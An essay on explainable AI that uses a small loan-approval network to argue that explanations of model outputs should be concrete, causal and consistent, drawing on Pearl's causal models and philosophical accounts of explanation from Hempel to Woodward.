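# Concrete, causal and consistent explanations: what a machine learning system needs in order to explain its outputs

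## What it means for a model to explain an output

Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) is the branch of research that tries to explain the outputs of machine learning systems to people, such as why a lender's model turned down an application or why a hospital's model flagged a scan. Work on it goes back at least to the expert systems of the 1980s, but researchers still don't agree on what "explanation" means. Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, defined interpreting as explaining or presenting something in terms a human can understand, and conceded that a formal definition of explanation remained elusive. Palacio, Lucieri and colleagues (2021), in *XAI Handbook*, collected definitions from a dozen works. Some define an explanation as information about an event's causal history, others as a simpler model that approximates the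 complicated one, and others as a list of the features that contributed to the output. Karimi (2026), in *Position*, complains that researchers now rely on surveys of surveys.

Three requirements for an explanation come up repeatedly. It should be concrete, meaning that it names definite things; causal, meaning that it identifies what the output depends on; and consistent, meaning that two explanations of the same model do not contradict each other. Each requirement has defenders in its own literature, but no standard text seems to state all three together. The requirements are easiest to understand when applied to a model small enough to examine part by part.

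### A function with every step in view

A trained model is a function. It takes an input, such as the entries on a form or the pixels of a photograph, and returns an output, such as a label or a number; in symbols, f: X → Y. Engineers choose the general shape of the function, and a training procedure then adjusts the numbers inside it, its parameters, until the outputs on a large set of examples come out mostly right. Gilpin, in *Explaining Explanations in AI*, a set of lecture slides, boils the procedure down to a rule of thumb: after a right answer do more of whatever happened in the middle, after a wrong one do less of it. Nobody specifies what should happen in the middle. Ted Sumers, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, likens the process to growing a plant, as opposed to putting up a building, in Chicago Booth's *Can We Break Open AI's Black Box?*

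Suppose a lender's model takes two inputs from an application form, J and S. J is 1 if the applicant has a steady job, S is 1 if the applicant has savings, and each is 0 otherwise. The model approves exactly when S = 1. Suppose also that it is a neural network, a function that chains together small units, each of which multiplies its inputs by weights, adds the products and passes on the result. This network has two hidden units, which lie between the input and the output. The first computes h₁ = J + S and the second copies J, so h₂ = J. The output is h₁ − h₂, where 1 means approval and 0 means rejection.

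For an applicant with a job and no savings, the first unit gives 1, the second gives 1, the difference is 0, and the model rejects the applicant. That record is complete, but the job entry appears in it twice, with full weight each time, so someone reading it line by line could easily conclude that the job affected the decision, when in fact its two contributions cancel. A line of algebra shows this for two hidden units, but nobody can work it out by inspection for a model with billions of parameters.

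In a post on causal methods, Stanford AI Lab calls it something of a paradox that deep networks are hard to explain even though researchers have ground-truth knowledge of how each component affects the others. A network is a closed, deterministic system, so researchers can describe its operations at any level of detail. Such a description is useful in a classroom, but it doesn't answer the questions that lead people to ask for explanations, such as whether the model treats all groups fairly or is safe to deploy. Even when a network adds three numbers without error, researchers may still not know whether it adds the first two and then the third or uses another method.

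Palacio and colleagues treat weights, gradients and other undisputed facts about a model as the explanandum, the thing that calls for explanation. They define an explanation as a description of those facts that helps a person understand something about them. By that standard, a printout of every operation is raw material, though it might become an explanation for an engineer but not for an applicant.

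### Four answers to one rejection

A lender's model rejects an applicant who has neither a job nor savings, and the applicant asks the lender to explain the rejection. The lender could describe what happened by saying that the form showed J = 0 and S = 0 and the model returned a rejection. It could trace how the model computed that output, which here means reporting three zeros. It could say why the model rejected the application rather than approving it, which is that the savings entry was 0 and the model would have approved if it had been 1. Or it could justify the rejection, perhaps by arguing that people without savings default more often and that a lender may fairly take this into account.

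Justification differs from the rest because it depends on claims about lending, fairness and law, which inspecting the network cannot settle. Zerilli's *Explaining Machine Learning Decisions* deals only with explanations that purport to justify automated decisions, on the ground that most XAI research aims to let interested parties assess whether a decision is justified. That may be the usual motive, but an explanation can be accurate without justifying the decision. If the model had rejected everyone whose surname begins with M, then "your surname begins with M" would accurately explain a rejection but would not justify it. Conversely, "you have no steady job" sounds like a respectable reason for caution, but it is false as an account of this model.

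Karimi sorts requests for explanation by whether they concern the data, the model or a single decision. "What?" questions are about what explains the data's distribution and what underlying factors generate it. "How?" questions are about how the model transforms inputs into outputs and how its internal mechanisms function. "Why (not)?" questions are about why the model made a decision for one input and why that decision would have differed with another. A question's wording is a poor guide to its category. For example, "Why are most successful applicants male?" starts with "why" but is a question about the data. The scheme leaves out justification, which seems right if the aim is to sort questions that a causal model could answer.

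The distinction between "how" and "why" is less firm than the labels suggest. *Explaining Explanations in AI* (Mittelstadt, Russell and Wachter, 2019) makes a similar distinction between transparency, which concerns how a model functions internally, and post-hoc interpretation, which concerns how it behaved and why. It classes visualisations of influential pixels as post-hoc interpretation, whereas Karimi classes them under "how". According to Gilpin's slides, these visualisations answer why a particular input leads to a particular output, but not why those inputs were important or how the output could be changed. There are good reasons to think that an answer to "why" must cover those two points, and anyone who accepts this will agree with Karimi's classification.

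### Rather than what?

Miller (2018), in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed more than 250 publications from philosophy, psychology and cognitive science on how people explain things to each other. The first major finding is that explanations are contrastive, meaning that people ask why P happened instead of Q, rather than simply why P happened. Miller calls Q the foil, and speakers often leave it unsaid. A later paper, *Contrastive Explanation* (2018), identifies Alan Garfinkel's 1981 work as apparently the first to make this case.

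*Contrastive explanation* also distinguishes two kinds of contrast that are easy to confuse. The alternative may be hypothetical, as when someone asks why the algorithm gave this output and not the one they expected. Or it may be an actual event, as when someone asks why the algorithm gave this output now and a different one on another occasion. The loan applicant might mean either. If she asks why the model rejected her when it could have approved her, the answer is her savings entry. If she asks why it rejected her and approved her neighbour, who has both a job and savings, someone has to compare two forms that differ in two places and notice that only one of the differences matters. If she asks why the lender approved her last year on an identical form, nothing on the form can be the answer, so the lender must have changed the model.

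A contrast also shortens the answer. A complete list of the causes of the rejection would include every weight in the network and the fact that the computer was on. According to Miller, people rarely if ever want a complete list; they pick one or two causes from a sometimes infinite number, and biases influence which ones they pick. *Causal Explanations from the Geometric Properties of ReLU Neural Networks* (2026), a paper on extracting explanations from one common type of network, describes a similar ideal, in which an explanation is as comprehensive as possible but contains only the minimum information needed for comprehension. In that paper, a user builds up a picture of the system's behaviour by asking it "why" and "why not" questions in turn.

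Miller also found that statistical generalisations make unsatisfying explanations unless accompanied by a causal explanation of the generalisation. The lender could truthfully tell the applicant that it rejects nine in ten people without a steady job, but she would still be entitled to ask why a steady job matters to the decision.

### Causes, interventions and counterfactuals

A structural causal model, in the form that the computer scientist Judea Pearl developed, is a set of variables, some of which are background variables. Background variables have no equation, only a probability for each value they might take. Each of the others has an equation that determines its value from the values of its causes.

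For the loan example, half of all applicants have a steady job. Savings match job status in 90% of cases, because jobs produce savings. Turning that into an equation for S requires some assumption about the exceptions, and a simple one is that people come in three types, in the same proportions with and without a job. Eighty per cent have savings if they have a steady job and not otherwise, 10% have savings whatever happens (an inheritance, perhaps), and 10% never have any. S then follows from J and the person's type, and the decision follows from S. Out of 1,000 applicants:

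| Steady job (J) | Savings (S) | Applicants | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 450 | approve |
| 1 | 0 | 50 | reject |
| 0 | 1 | 50 | approve |
| 0 | 0 | 450 | reject |

An observational question is about which things tend to occur together. We can answer it from the table, which shows that the model approves 90% of applicants with a job and 10% of those without.

An intervention sets a variable to a chosen value, cutting it off from its usual causes, and leaves the other equations unchanged. In Pearl's notation, giving someone a job in this way is do(J = 1). If a charity gave steady jobs to people at random and waited for them to save, 90% of the recipients would get their loans. This matches the observed figure only because nothing in this example influences both jobs and savings.

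Neither association nor causation implies the other. *Counterfactual explainability and analysis of variance* (2024) gives an example of causation without association. Let W₁ and W₂ each be set to +1 or −1 by a separate fair coin toss, and let the outcome Y be their product. Knowing W₁ doesn't help predict Y, which is still +1 half the time, but flipping W₁ always flips Y. The paper also uses weather forecasting to illustrate association without causation. A television presenter reports a forecasting model's output, so the presenter's words predict the weather exactly as well as the model does, but only the model can forecast.

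A counterfactual concerns one case that has already happened, such as whether an applicant with no job and no savings would have got her loan if she had had a steady job. Pearl's procedure has three steps. The first, abduction, is to infer her background from what actually happened. She has no savings, so she is not one of those who have savings whether or not they are employed. That leaves a probability of 8/9 that she would save if employed and 1/9 that she never would. The second step, action, is to set J to 1. The third, prediction, is to run the equations again with her background held fixed, which gives approval with probability 8/9. For an applicant who has a job but no savings, abduction leaves only the type that never saves, so changing J would not have helped.

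The figure of 8/9 depends on the assumption about types. Other equations fit the same table and predict the same results for every intervention on J, but give her a chance anywhere from 8/9 to certainty. Even an experiment that assigned jobs at random could not show which equations are right. Statements of the form "you would have been approved if" therefore need some care, at least when they describe a change in a person's life rather than a change to the entries on a form.

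### The model and the world

So far the causal model has described the applicants' world. The lender's model has a different causal structure, whose variables are the two form entries, the hidden units and the output. No arrow runs from the job entry to the savings entry, since typing a 1 in one box does not fill in the other. Changing only the J entry leaves the decision unchanged for all 1,000 applicants, but actually getting a job may well change an applicant's decision, because a job tends to lead to savings.

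The lender can therefore tell her that her job status made no difference to the model's decision, and also that a steady job would probably have got her the loan. Both statements are true, although they sound incompatible, because the first is about intervening on the model's input and the second is about intervening on her actual employment.

Karimi uses separate notation for the predictive model and the causal model of the world, but classifies "How can I change my loan rejection?" as a question about the decision. The loan example suggests that answering it requires both models. The predictive model shows that the decision depends on savings, and the causal model shows how a person might acquire them, such as by getting a job. A method that only edits form entries would correctly report that changing the job entry, J, doesn't change the decision, and the applicant might conclude that a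 job was not worth looking for.

The confusion can do harm in medicine. *Causality in Explainable AI*, a post from CHAI, a British group that works on healthcare AI, describes a hypothetical system that flags a patient as being at risk of sepsis and an explanation tool that names low blood pressure as the leading factor. The tool has only identified a feature that the model used, but a clinician will naturally conclude that sepsis has lowered the patient's blood pressure. The post also shows a real classifier for a type of brain cancer. The classifier is right on two scans, but the tool highlights the tumour on one and the patient's eyeball on the other. The eyeball caused the classification without causing the tumour. Some researchers expect practitioners to keep mixing up these two kinds of cause, while CHAI is more hopeful about people who know of the danger.

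Simplified approximations of a model can mislead in a related way. Mittelstadt and colleagues observe that most XAI work produces approximations of complicated models, and they compare these with Newtonian physics, which works well for engineers within its limits and fails outside them. They argue that an approximation can explain reliably only if its recipients know where it stops working. In the loan example, the rule "approve anyone with a steady job" reproduces 900 of the 1,000 decisions, so it predicts what the lender will do fairly well. But it is the wrong answer to the applicant's question, because the model's output never depends on the job entry.

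### Concrete, causal, consistent

Several texts come close to the three requirements but don't state them as a set. Gilpin asks that an explanation be interpretable, meaning that people can understand it, and complete, meaning that it describes the system's operation accurately. Gilpin adds a category for explanations that also "answer why". Dasgupta and Frost (2022), in *Framework for Evaluating Faithfulness of Local Explanations*, want explanations that make sense to a human user and accurately reflect the model. *In Terms of Explainability* (2026), on software systems that explain themselves, has a longer list that includes adaptable timing and scope, and treats a substantial share of its requirements as optional.

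An explanation is concrete if it names definite, checkable things at a level its recipient understands. *From Explainable to Explained AI* (2025) gives the example of a classifier that seems to tell cows from camels but actually ignores the animal and distinguishes meadows from deserts. Anyone can test that explanation by showing the classifier a cow in a desert. By contrast, "The model predicts survival perfectly because a famous pathologist developed it" offers nothing to test about how the model functions. An explanation must also be useful to the person receiving it. The value of h₁, for example, is definite but useless to the applicant. Similarly, Karimi points out that even a perfect causal model of an image's pixels would be unhelpful without a translation into concepts that people use. How much translation an explanation needs depends on who receives it and for what purpose, which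 is why *Beware of "Explanations" of AI* (2025) calls the search for a good explanation an ill-defined problem at present.

An explanation is causal if it states what the output depends on under intervention. It should also make clear whether the intervention is on the model's input, its internal parts or the world. Doshi-Velez and Kim warned that a feasible explanation may not correspond to any causal structure. An attribution, which scores how much each feature contributed, can have this fault. Palacio and colleagues, however, hold that causality plays a fundamental role in explanation but is not indispensable, and *Human-aligned Deep Learning* (2025) notes work in which semantic and justificatory explanations also help people. Still, it is hard to see how a non-causal explanation could answer why the model produced this output and not another.

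Consistency means that explanations do not contradict one another across runs, similar inputs, methods or occasions. *Shedding Light on Black Box Machine Learning Algorithms* (2018) states part of this as axioms for methods that score features: identical cases must get identical explanations, similar cases similar ones, and different cases different ones. *Local Universal Explainer (LUX)* (2023) reports that leading explainers gave conflicting explanations, and that a single explainer could break even the first axiom by explaining the same case differently on consecutive calls, because it generates its data at random. The axiom about different cases looks too strong. If a model rejects two applicants because they have no savings, both should get the same explanation, even if only one of them has a job.

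Two explanations can differ without contradicting each other. *Beware of "Explanations" of AI* points out that one input and output can have several satisfactory explanations, and the lender's two statements about the job are an example. A workable test for contradiction is whether two explanations predict different results for the same intervention. If they do, at least one is wrong.

Consistent explanations can also be unfaithful, meaning that they don't match how the model reached its output. For example, an explainer for the loan model could attribute a rejection to the lack of a job whenever the applicant has none, and to the lack of savings otherwise. Its explanations would be concrete and wouldn't change between runs, but they would give the wrong cause for 450 of the 500 rejections in the table.

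## Philosophical accounts of explanation, and whether it must be causal

Philosophers of science have argued about what counts as an explanation since at least 1948, when Carl Hempel and Paul Oppenheim published a logical analysis of explanation. In *Axe the X in XAI*, Páez counts at least a dozen analyses since then. Only some of them require an explanation to cite causes, and they differ noticeably on what counts as an explanation of the rejected loan.

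### Deriving the outcome from laws

Hempel's deductive-nomological account ("nomological" means "involving laws") treats an explanation as an argument. Its premises are general laws and statements of particular facts, and its conclusion describes the event. The conclusion must follow by deduction, every premise must be true, and the laws must be truly general, as opposed to lists of particular cases in disguise. For the applicant with neither a job nor savings, the lender could offer this:

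- Law: the model rejects every form on which S = 0.
- Fact: her form shows S = 0.
- Conclusion: the model rejects her form.

That looks right, but worse arguments also meet the conditions. "The model rejects every form on which J = 0 and S = 0" is just as true, and her rejection follows from it, but it doesn't show that the job entry is irrelevant. The deduction also works in reverse. The model rejects only forms with S = 0, and it rejected hers, so her form has S = 0. By Hempel's conditions, the rejection would then explain her savings entry. Buijsman (2023), in *Why and How Should We Explain AI?*, gives the familiar example that an object's length explains the length of its shadow, but nobody would explain the object's length by its shadow. *Counterfactual Instances Explain Little* (2021) objects more generally that an argument can satisfy all the criteria and still fail to explain.

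Hempel's inductive-statistical account covers cases where the law is only probabilistic. The premises must then support the conclusion to a high degree, r. The model rejects 90% of applicants without a steady job, and she has none, so the lender could expect her rejection with r = 0.9. The account therefore lets the lender explain the rejection by her lack of a steady job, even though the model never uses that entry. Hempel partly fixed this by requiring explanations to use the most specific relevant information available, so anyone who knew about her savings would have to use them instead. Someone who didn't know about them could still offer the job explanation in good faith.

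Wesley Salmon's statistical relevance account does better. *How can we trust opaque systems?* (2025) describes it as dividing a population into the groups that are most informative about the outcome's probability. The rejection rate is 100% among applicants without savings and zero among the rest, and splitting either group by job status changes nothing, so job status isn't part of the explanation. The method succeeds here only because the table includes some people with only a job or only savings. If the lender had seen only applicants with both or neither, dividing them by job would have worked just as well.

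### Processes and mechanisms

Salmon later proposed a causal-mechanical account, in which explaining an event means showing how it fits into the world's network of causal processes and interactions. A causal process carries a mark, or its own structure, continuously through space and time. A rolling ball is a causal process because a scratch on the ball travels with it, whereas a moving shadow is not. Processes interact when they meet and change each other, as when two particles collide.

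On a literal reading of this account, the electrical events in the lender's computer explain the loan decision. Those events are real causes, but there are too many of them. When an applicant has a job and no savings, the 1 in the job box sends signals through both hidden units to the output, where they cancel. Unbroken physical processes connect the job entry to the rejection, so it's hard to see how the account could exclude the entry from the explanation, even though changing it would have made no difference.

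The new mechanists, among them Peter Machamer, Lindley Darden and Carl Craver, explain a phenomenon by showing how entities and activities regularly produce it. In the loan model, the entities would be the hidden units and the output, and the activities would be adding, copying and subtracting. This description shows the cancellation and is a good answer to someone who asks how the model handles a form, but the applicant would still have to work out which entry had mattered. Páez doubts that this description identifies a mechanism at all, because the new mechanists identify entities by their physical properties and locations, whereas a unit in a network is a step in a calculation.

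### Causal histories

David Lewis held that explaining an event means giving information about its causal history. "Her savings entry was 0", "somebody submitted the form" and "an engineer chose a network with two hidden units" all do that. Her lack of a job in real life is probably part of the history too, since it probably kept her from saving, although the job box on the form is not. Lewis's view therefore counts many facts as explanatory, and something else, such as the contrast in her question, has to narrow them down.

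Lewis analysed causation as dependence, which roughly means that the effect would not have happened without the cause. *The Philosophy of X in XAI* (McDonnell, 2023) describes a well-known difficulty with this analysis. Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a window, and Suzy's arrives first and breaks it. She obviously caused the break, yet the window would have broken without her, because Billy's rock was on its way.

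McDonnell builds a loan case on the same pattern. A lender tells a rejected applicant that his employment contract is too short, but the system would have rejected him anyway because of his ethnicity. The explanation is true in a way, but it conceals the discrimination. It doesn't explain why the system rejected him rather than accepting him, since a longer contract would not have got him accepted. *Causal Explanations through Counterfactual Variable Attributions* (Lee, Plecko and Bareinboim, 2025) puts Lewis's view in mathematical form and deals with backup causes by considering changes to several variables together. If it rains while a sprinkler is running, stopping either one leaves the grass wet, but stopping both doesn't.

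### What would change under intervention

*Counterfactual Instances Explain Little* counts James Woodward's account among those that now dominate the field. On this account an explanation supports answers about what would happen if things were different. Woodward first says what an intervention is, and Buijsman quotes the conditions. An intervention on X, meant to test its effect on Y, must:

1. cause X to take its value;
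2. override the other causes of X;
3. affect Y only by way of X;
4. be statistically independent of any other cause of Y that works by a route around X.

A clerk who changes only the job box meets condition 3 for an intervention on that box. Giving the applicant a job does not, because the job also leads to savings, which affect the decision through the other box.

On Woodward's account, an explanation consists of a generalisation G, which relates changes in X to changes in Y, and the statement that X has the value x. It must meet three conditions. First, the explanation and the fact explained must both be true, at least approximately. Second, G must imply that Y takes its actual value when an intervention sets X to x. Third, some intervention that moves X to another value must change Y, and G must correctly give the new value of Y.

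For the loan, G is "the output equals S" and the statement is "S = 0". Setting S to 1 produces an approval, as G predicts, so the explanation passes. "She has no steady job" fails because changing the job entry alone does not alter the output. The backwards argument also fails, because overruling the decision would not put savings on her form. The definition is lenient in that X can be a list of variables, so citing J = 0 and S = 0 together also passes, though a true G would show that J has no effect.

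Beckers (2022), in *Causal Explanations and XAI*, adds the practical requirement that an explanation should state which variables it assumes to be safe from intervention. In a similar loan case, it should state the assumption that the applicant's savings will continue to be determined in the same way as before.

### Deeper and shallower explanations

Buijsman (2022), in *Defining Explanation and Explanatory Depth in XAI*, recommends Woodward's definition for XAI. An explanation, on this proposal, is a generalisation that shows what happens in counterfactual cases. Many tools that go by the name "counterfactual" fall short of it, because they return one altered input with a different outcome and no generalisation that covers the actual case along with a range of others. (Karimi cites Baron for a related complaint, that such methods lack causal grounding.)

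The definition also gives a way to compare explanations. A generalisation is deeper if its variables are more abstract, its scope is broader or its predictions are more accurate. For example, "The output equals S, whatever J is" is deeper than "With no job, changing S from 0 to 1 gives an approval", because the first covers all four possible forms and the second covers only two.

Accuracy here has to mean correctly predicting the results of interventions. The rule "approve anyone with a steady job" matches 900 of the 1,000 real decisions, but it is right about only two of the four possible forms and wrong every time someone changes only the job box. Scoring the rule on real applicants would therefore make it look much deeper than it is.

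An explanation can also be too abstract. McDonnell borrows an example from the philosopher Stephen Yablo, in which a pigeon trained to peck at all and only red things pecks at a scarlet patch. "Because it was scarlet" wrongly suggests that the pigeon would not have pecked at a crimson patch, and "because it was coloured" wrongly suggests that it would have pecked at a blue one. "Because it was red" is better than both, unless the laboratory has only scarlet and transparent patches, in which case neither of the others would be misleading.

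Buijsman's criteria resemble earlier work by Christopher Hitchcock and Woodward, who tie depth to the range of changes over which a generalisation still holds. *Finely tuned models sacrifice explanatory depth* (2019) argues that this range does not capture everything that makes an explanation deep. Its title suggests that depth also depends on how finely tuned a model is.

### Can a network be too complicated to explain?

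Adrian Erasmus, Tyler Brunet and Eyal Fisher argued in 2021 that complexity never makes a phenomenon unexplainable. They reason that if we replace one law, L, in a deductive explanation with a long list of laws that together entail L, the explanation becomes harder to follow. But the conclusion still follows by deduction, so it is still an explanation, however many laws we add. They do not claim that the explanation remains a *good* one. Páez quotes their argument at length to reject it.

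They apply the four accounts, from Hempel's to the new mechanists', to an image classifier. The deductive version lists every weight and connection in the network, adds the input's values and the rule that the network picks the most probable class, and derives the label. The causal-mechanical version describes nodes that pass signals along edges, much as neurons do. Their statistical version instead uses details of the classifier's training to explain its accuracy rate. Páez objects that Hempel wanted to explain individual events rather than rates of this kind.

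Páez's main reply is that the claim is either trivial or false. It is trivial if "explanation" means whatever set of causes or states produced the output, known or unknown, because every output has one. It is false if it means that people can always produce an explanatory text, a true description of where the output came from. Páez gives several reasons:

- Non-linear units make the effect of one input depend on all the others, so nobody can make sense of how the parameters relate to the original features.
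- Many different settings of the parameters give equally accurate models, so nobody can verify which of them produced the output.
- A trained network is a custom-made device, and a description of it is a long conjunction of particular facts, which Hempel said a law must not be.

The point about verification seems to me the weakest.

A network that copied S would treat every form exactly as the lender's network does, so an outsider who can only submit forms cannot tell which one is running. The lender, however, can open the file and read the weights. Páez's worry about non-linear units concerns comprehension, which Erasmus and colleagues had explicitly set aside. Hempel's text supports Páez on laws, although the requirement is awkward even in physics, since Kepler's laws of planetary motion mention a particular object, the sun. The weights are also particular facts, but the rule they implement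 covers any form that anyone might submit.

So complexity alone doesn't prevent the deduction, but the deduction only repeats the printout of every operation, and few people who ask for an explanation want that. Páez would drop the word "explanation" and aim for understanding, which shows in successful use. One mark of understanding, taken from the philosophers Jaakko Kuorikoski and Petri Ylikoski, is the ability to say what would have happened if things had been different. This is close to Woodward's account, and Páez wonders why Erasmus and colleagues passed over it. Their stated reason was that counterfactual accounts depend too much on context to fit their thesis.

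### Karimi's two theorems

Woodward's definition requires one true generalisation. Karimi requires much more, arguing that a correct answer exists, the true causal model of the system, and that XAI lacks consensus because researchers have neglected it. The argument concerns Karimi's six questions, two each about the data, the model and a single decision.

Karimi defines an answer as accurate and complete if it exactly matches the predictions of M, the true structural causal model. Answers about the data must match M's observational probabilities, answers about the model must match M's predictions under intervention, and answers about decisions must match M's counterfactuals.

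According to the sufficiency theorem, full access to M is enough to answer all six questions. The theorem assumes that causation never runs in a circle, that no unmeasured variable influences two measured ones, and that the background variables are well defined. The proof shows that M provides all three kinds of prediction. The equations and background probabilities together fix how often every combination of values occurs. Replacing an equation with a fixed value gives the effect of an intervention. The steps of abduction, action and prediction give the counterfactuals. Each of the six questions can be answered with one of these kinds of prediction, so M is sufficient for them all.

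The necessity theorem states that a rival model, M̂, must get at least one of the six questions wrong if it differs from M in at least one equation or in its background probabilities. To prove this, Karimi supposes that M̂ answers all six correctly and tries to derive a contradiction. A different model may imply different observations; if it doesn't, it may imply different results for an intervention; and if those match too, it may imply different counterfactuals. To guarantee that at least one answer differs, Karimi assumes that the six questions are separating, meaning that for any two different models M and M̂ in the class under consideration, at least one question Q has Q(M) ≠ Q(M̂).

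Under that assumption, M and M̂ give different answers to some question, and M's answer is correct by definition, so M̂'s is wrong. This reasoning does not depend on anything specific to causation. If someone defined a correct explanation as whatever a particular astrologer says, and assumed that no two astrologers agree about everything, the same steps would prove that this astrologer is both sufficient and necessary for explanation.

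Karimi anticipates the objection that the theorems are tautological and calls them a normative ideal, comparable to the Bayes optimal classifier, the theoretical limit on prediction that researchers approximate but rarely reach. The comparison is limited because people already agreed that a classifier should make few errors, whereas they dispute whether an explanation should match a causal model. For those who do want causal answers, the theorems clearly define the target.

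The separating assumption can also fail. In the loan example, 10% of people never have savings. A second model could split them into two types of 5% each, who have different reasons for not saving but behave identically. Its background probabilities differ, so it is a different model, but it makes all the same predictions about jobs, savings and decisions, including counterfactual ones. Either the assumption excludes such pairs from the start, or the two models must give different answers to "what factors generate the data?", and no evidence about those variables could show which answer was right.

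No single question requires all of M. To tell the applicant why the model rejected her, the lender needs to know the model's rule, but not how people come to have savings. In the longer proof, Karimi goes through the questions one by one and argues that observational data aren't enough to answer them. This supports the need for some causal knowledge, but it doesn't show that anyone needs all of M.

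Karimi concedes much of this. Finding the true model from data is computationally intractable in general, the number of samples needed can grow exponentially with the number of variables, and a hidden common cause can make the result wrong. The paper therefore recommends approximate and partial causal models, with as much causal detail as the recipient's purpose requires. It also reports an objection from psychology to the format of these models, though not to the demand for causes. According to this objection, people reason with intuitive theories of objects and forces and ask questions like "What if a reasonable person had acted differently?", which are hard to write as equations over variables.

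### Explanations that are not causal

Explanatory pluralists hold that there are several kinds of explanation, each with its own standards. Yao (2021), in *Explanatory Pluralism in Explainable AI*, distinguishes diagnostic explanations, which expose a model's inner mechanisms, from explications, which make its output understandable, and adds a category for stable generalisations about a model. *How can we trust opaque systems?* likewise concludes that different types of explanation suit different goals. This pluralism doesn't count against causal accounts, because exposing a mechanism is a causal task, and a generalisation that stays stable when someone changes the inputs is roughly what Woodward requires.

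Mathematics provides better counterexamples. The job entry never affects the loan model's output because (J + S) − J = S. Given the weights, the cancellation follows from algebra, and citing a cause would add nothing. Causes become relevant if someone asks about the weights themselves. If the output subtracted only half of h₂, it would equal S + J/2, and the job entry would affect it.

Another non-causal candidate is Philip Kitcher's unificationist account, in which an explanation brings many phenomena under one pattern of argument, as Newton's laws did for falling objects and planets. "A form with savings entry s gets output s" is such a pattern, and it fits all 1,000 applicants. Woodward's account selects the same generalisation. The two accounts would differ if the lender had seen only people with both a job and savings or with neither, because a pattern that used the job entry would then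 unify the cases equally well.

Associations can be useful without explaining an individual decision. Karimi accepts that correlation-based methods may be enough to detect patterns, biases or anomalies. A regulator who learned that the model approves 90% of people with jobs and 10% of people without would have a pattern to investigate, but wouldn't yet know which entry was responsible for a given decision. People also explain decisions to each other by giving reasons, but this approach looks less promising for these systems. *Explainable AI Does not Provide Reason Explanations* argues that such an explanation requires a decision-maker with recognisable concerns and beliefs, that black-box models don't meet this condition, and that XAI outputs are better described as causal explanations.

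Pragmatists say that the best explanation depends on context, but usefulness cannot be the only test. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) cites a study in which people trusted placebo explanations, which contained no useful information, about as much as genuine ones. If an explanation only had to inspire trust, the placebos would have been good enough.

Afroogh, Karimi and colleagues want to give up explaining opaque models to end users after the fact. They see a paradox, because a faithful explanation of a complicated model is too complicated for most users and a simple one is unfaithful. But simple explanations are not necessarily unfaithful. In the loan model, "the output equals S" is simple and exactly right, even though the network computes S indirectly. Whether large networks allow such summaries is an empirical question.

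Their other main criticism is that XAI confuses correlation with causation and the model with the world. Suppose that a tool flags age as important in a model that predicts loan defaults. The model may use age only to remove age-related variation from other variables, and age could then have no relationship with default. In Woodward's terms, age would still help to explain the prediction, because changing the age entry would change the output, but it would not help to explain who defaults.

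This warning is sound, but the standard by which the critique judges XAI is less well founded. Afroogh and colleagues present the deductive-nomological account as identifying causal relationships, but Hempel's conditions require only true premises, laws and a valid deduction. The backwards argument about the savings entry meets those conditions without citing a cause.

Instead of explanations, they propose that qualified experts verify and certify what a system does, much as doctors safely prescribed acetaminophen for decades without fully understanding how it works. They cite a study of 457 clinicians in which a biased AI system with explanations lowered diagnostic accuracy by 9.1 percentage points, and the explanations didn't help the clinicians notice the bias. This is serious evidence against the explanations in the study, but it doesn't show that a correct causal account of the bias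 would also have failed. Certification also wouldn't tell the loan applicant which entry led to her rejection, only that the model performs well overall.

### What data leave open

Causal models are hard to obtain partly for a mathematical reason. The causal hierarchy theorem concerns three levels of question, about observations, interventions and counterfactuals. As Lee and colleagues summarise it, data from a lower level underdetermine the answers at higher levels. This holds for almost all causal models.

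The loan table shows how this happens. In the world described earlier, jobs produce savings. In a second, imagined world, neither affects the other and both depend on family background. Half of the applicants come from comfortable families, and all of these applicants and no others have jobs. Savings match family background in 90% of cases. This world produces the same table, with 450, 50, 50 and 450 applicants in its four rows. But if a charity gave out jobs at random, 90% of the recipients would get loans in the first world and only 50% in the second. The lender could not learn which world it was in from a million more rows of the same kind. It could learn this from the charity's experiment, but not what would have happened to one particular applicant.

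Lee and colleagues prove a strong version of this for variables with two values. They define a score for how much each variable contributed to an event, and show that if hidden common causes are possible, observational data alone cannot narrow the score's range. The same data fit one model in which the score has its highest possible value and another in which it has its lowest.

The lender's network is in a different position, because the theorem applies to people who have only lower-level data. The lender has the equations. It can set any entry or hidden unit to any value and run the network again. Once the input is fixed, no hidden background remains for abduction to infer, so a counterfactual about the output is simply another run. (A system that draws random numbers, as language models usually do when choosing words, also needs a record of the draws.)

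What an auditor can learn about the model depends on what they can access. If they have only past decisions, and every applicant had either both a job and savings or neither, they cannot tell whether the model used the job entry or the savings entry. They could find out if they were allowed to submit one test form with J = 1 and S = 0. Test forms would not reveal the hidden units, however, so the auditor would need the file to examine those.

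A network's size makes it hard to understand even with complete access to it. Karimi describes mechanistic interpretability, the research that traces computations inside networks, as a successful case of exact causal discovery, but adds that nobody can comprehend billions of low-level nodes. Researchers have to group the nodes into fewer variables that people understand, and the network's file doesn't list those variables.

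## Concreteness: what an explanation should name

Anyone who groups a network's nodes into fewer variables has to decide what those variables stand for. Asking for a "concrete" explanation doesn't settle this, because people use the word in three ways. They may want an explanation that covers a particular case rather than a general tendency, one that names definite entities someone could check rather than vague influences, or one in terms they already understand.

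The aims of being particular, definite and easy to understand can conflict. The values of the hidden units are definite and particular to the loan applicant's case, but they are useless to her. "Your application looked risky" is easy to follow, but nobody can tell which entry it refers to or how to test it. "Your savings entry was 0" does better on all three counts, though it doesn't explain how the system treats other people's forms. For that, she needs the general rule, which is less particular but just as definite.

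*Explainability Is in the Mind of the Beholder* (Sokol and Flach, 2021) describes a similar tension, using a distinction from Todd Kulesza and colleagues. An understanding is complete to the extent that it applies generally, and sound to the extent that it describes a particular phenomenon accurately, without oversimplifying. A complete but unsound understanding is likely to be too broad to be informative, while a sound but incomplete one may be too specific. The right balance between completeness and soundness depends on the person.

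### Levels of description

The vision scientist David Marr held that people can understand an information-processing system at three levels: what problem it solves, what representation and procedure it uses, and what physical device carries out the procedure. For the lender's model, the top level is "the output equals S", the middle level is the two hidden units and the subtraction, and the bottom level is the electronics. All three descriptions are definite and true. Marr argued that nobody can understand how birds fly by studying only feathers, because understanding the shape of a feather requires some knowledge of aerodynamics.

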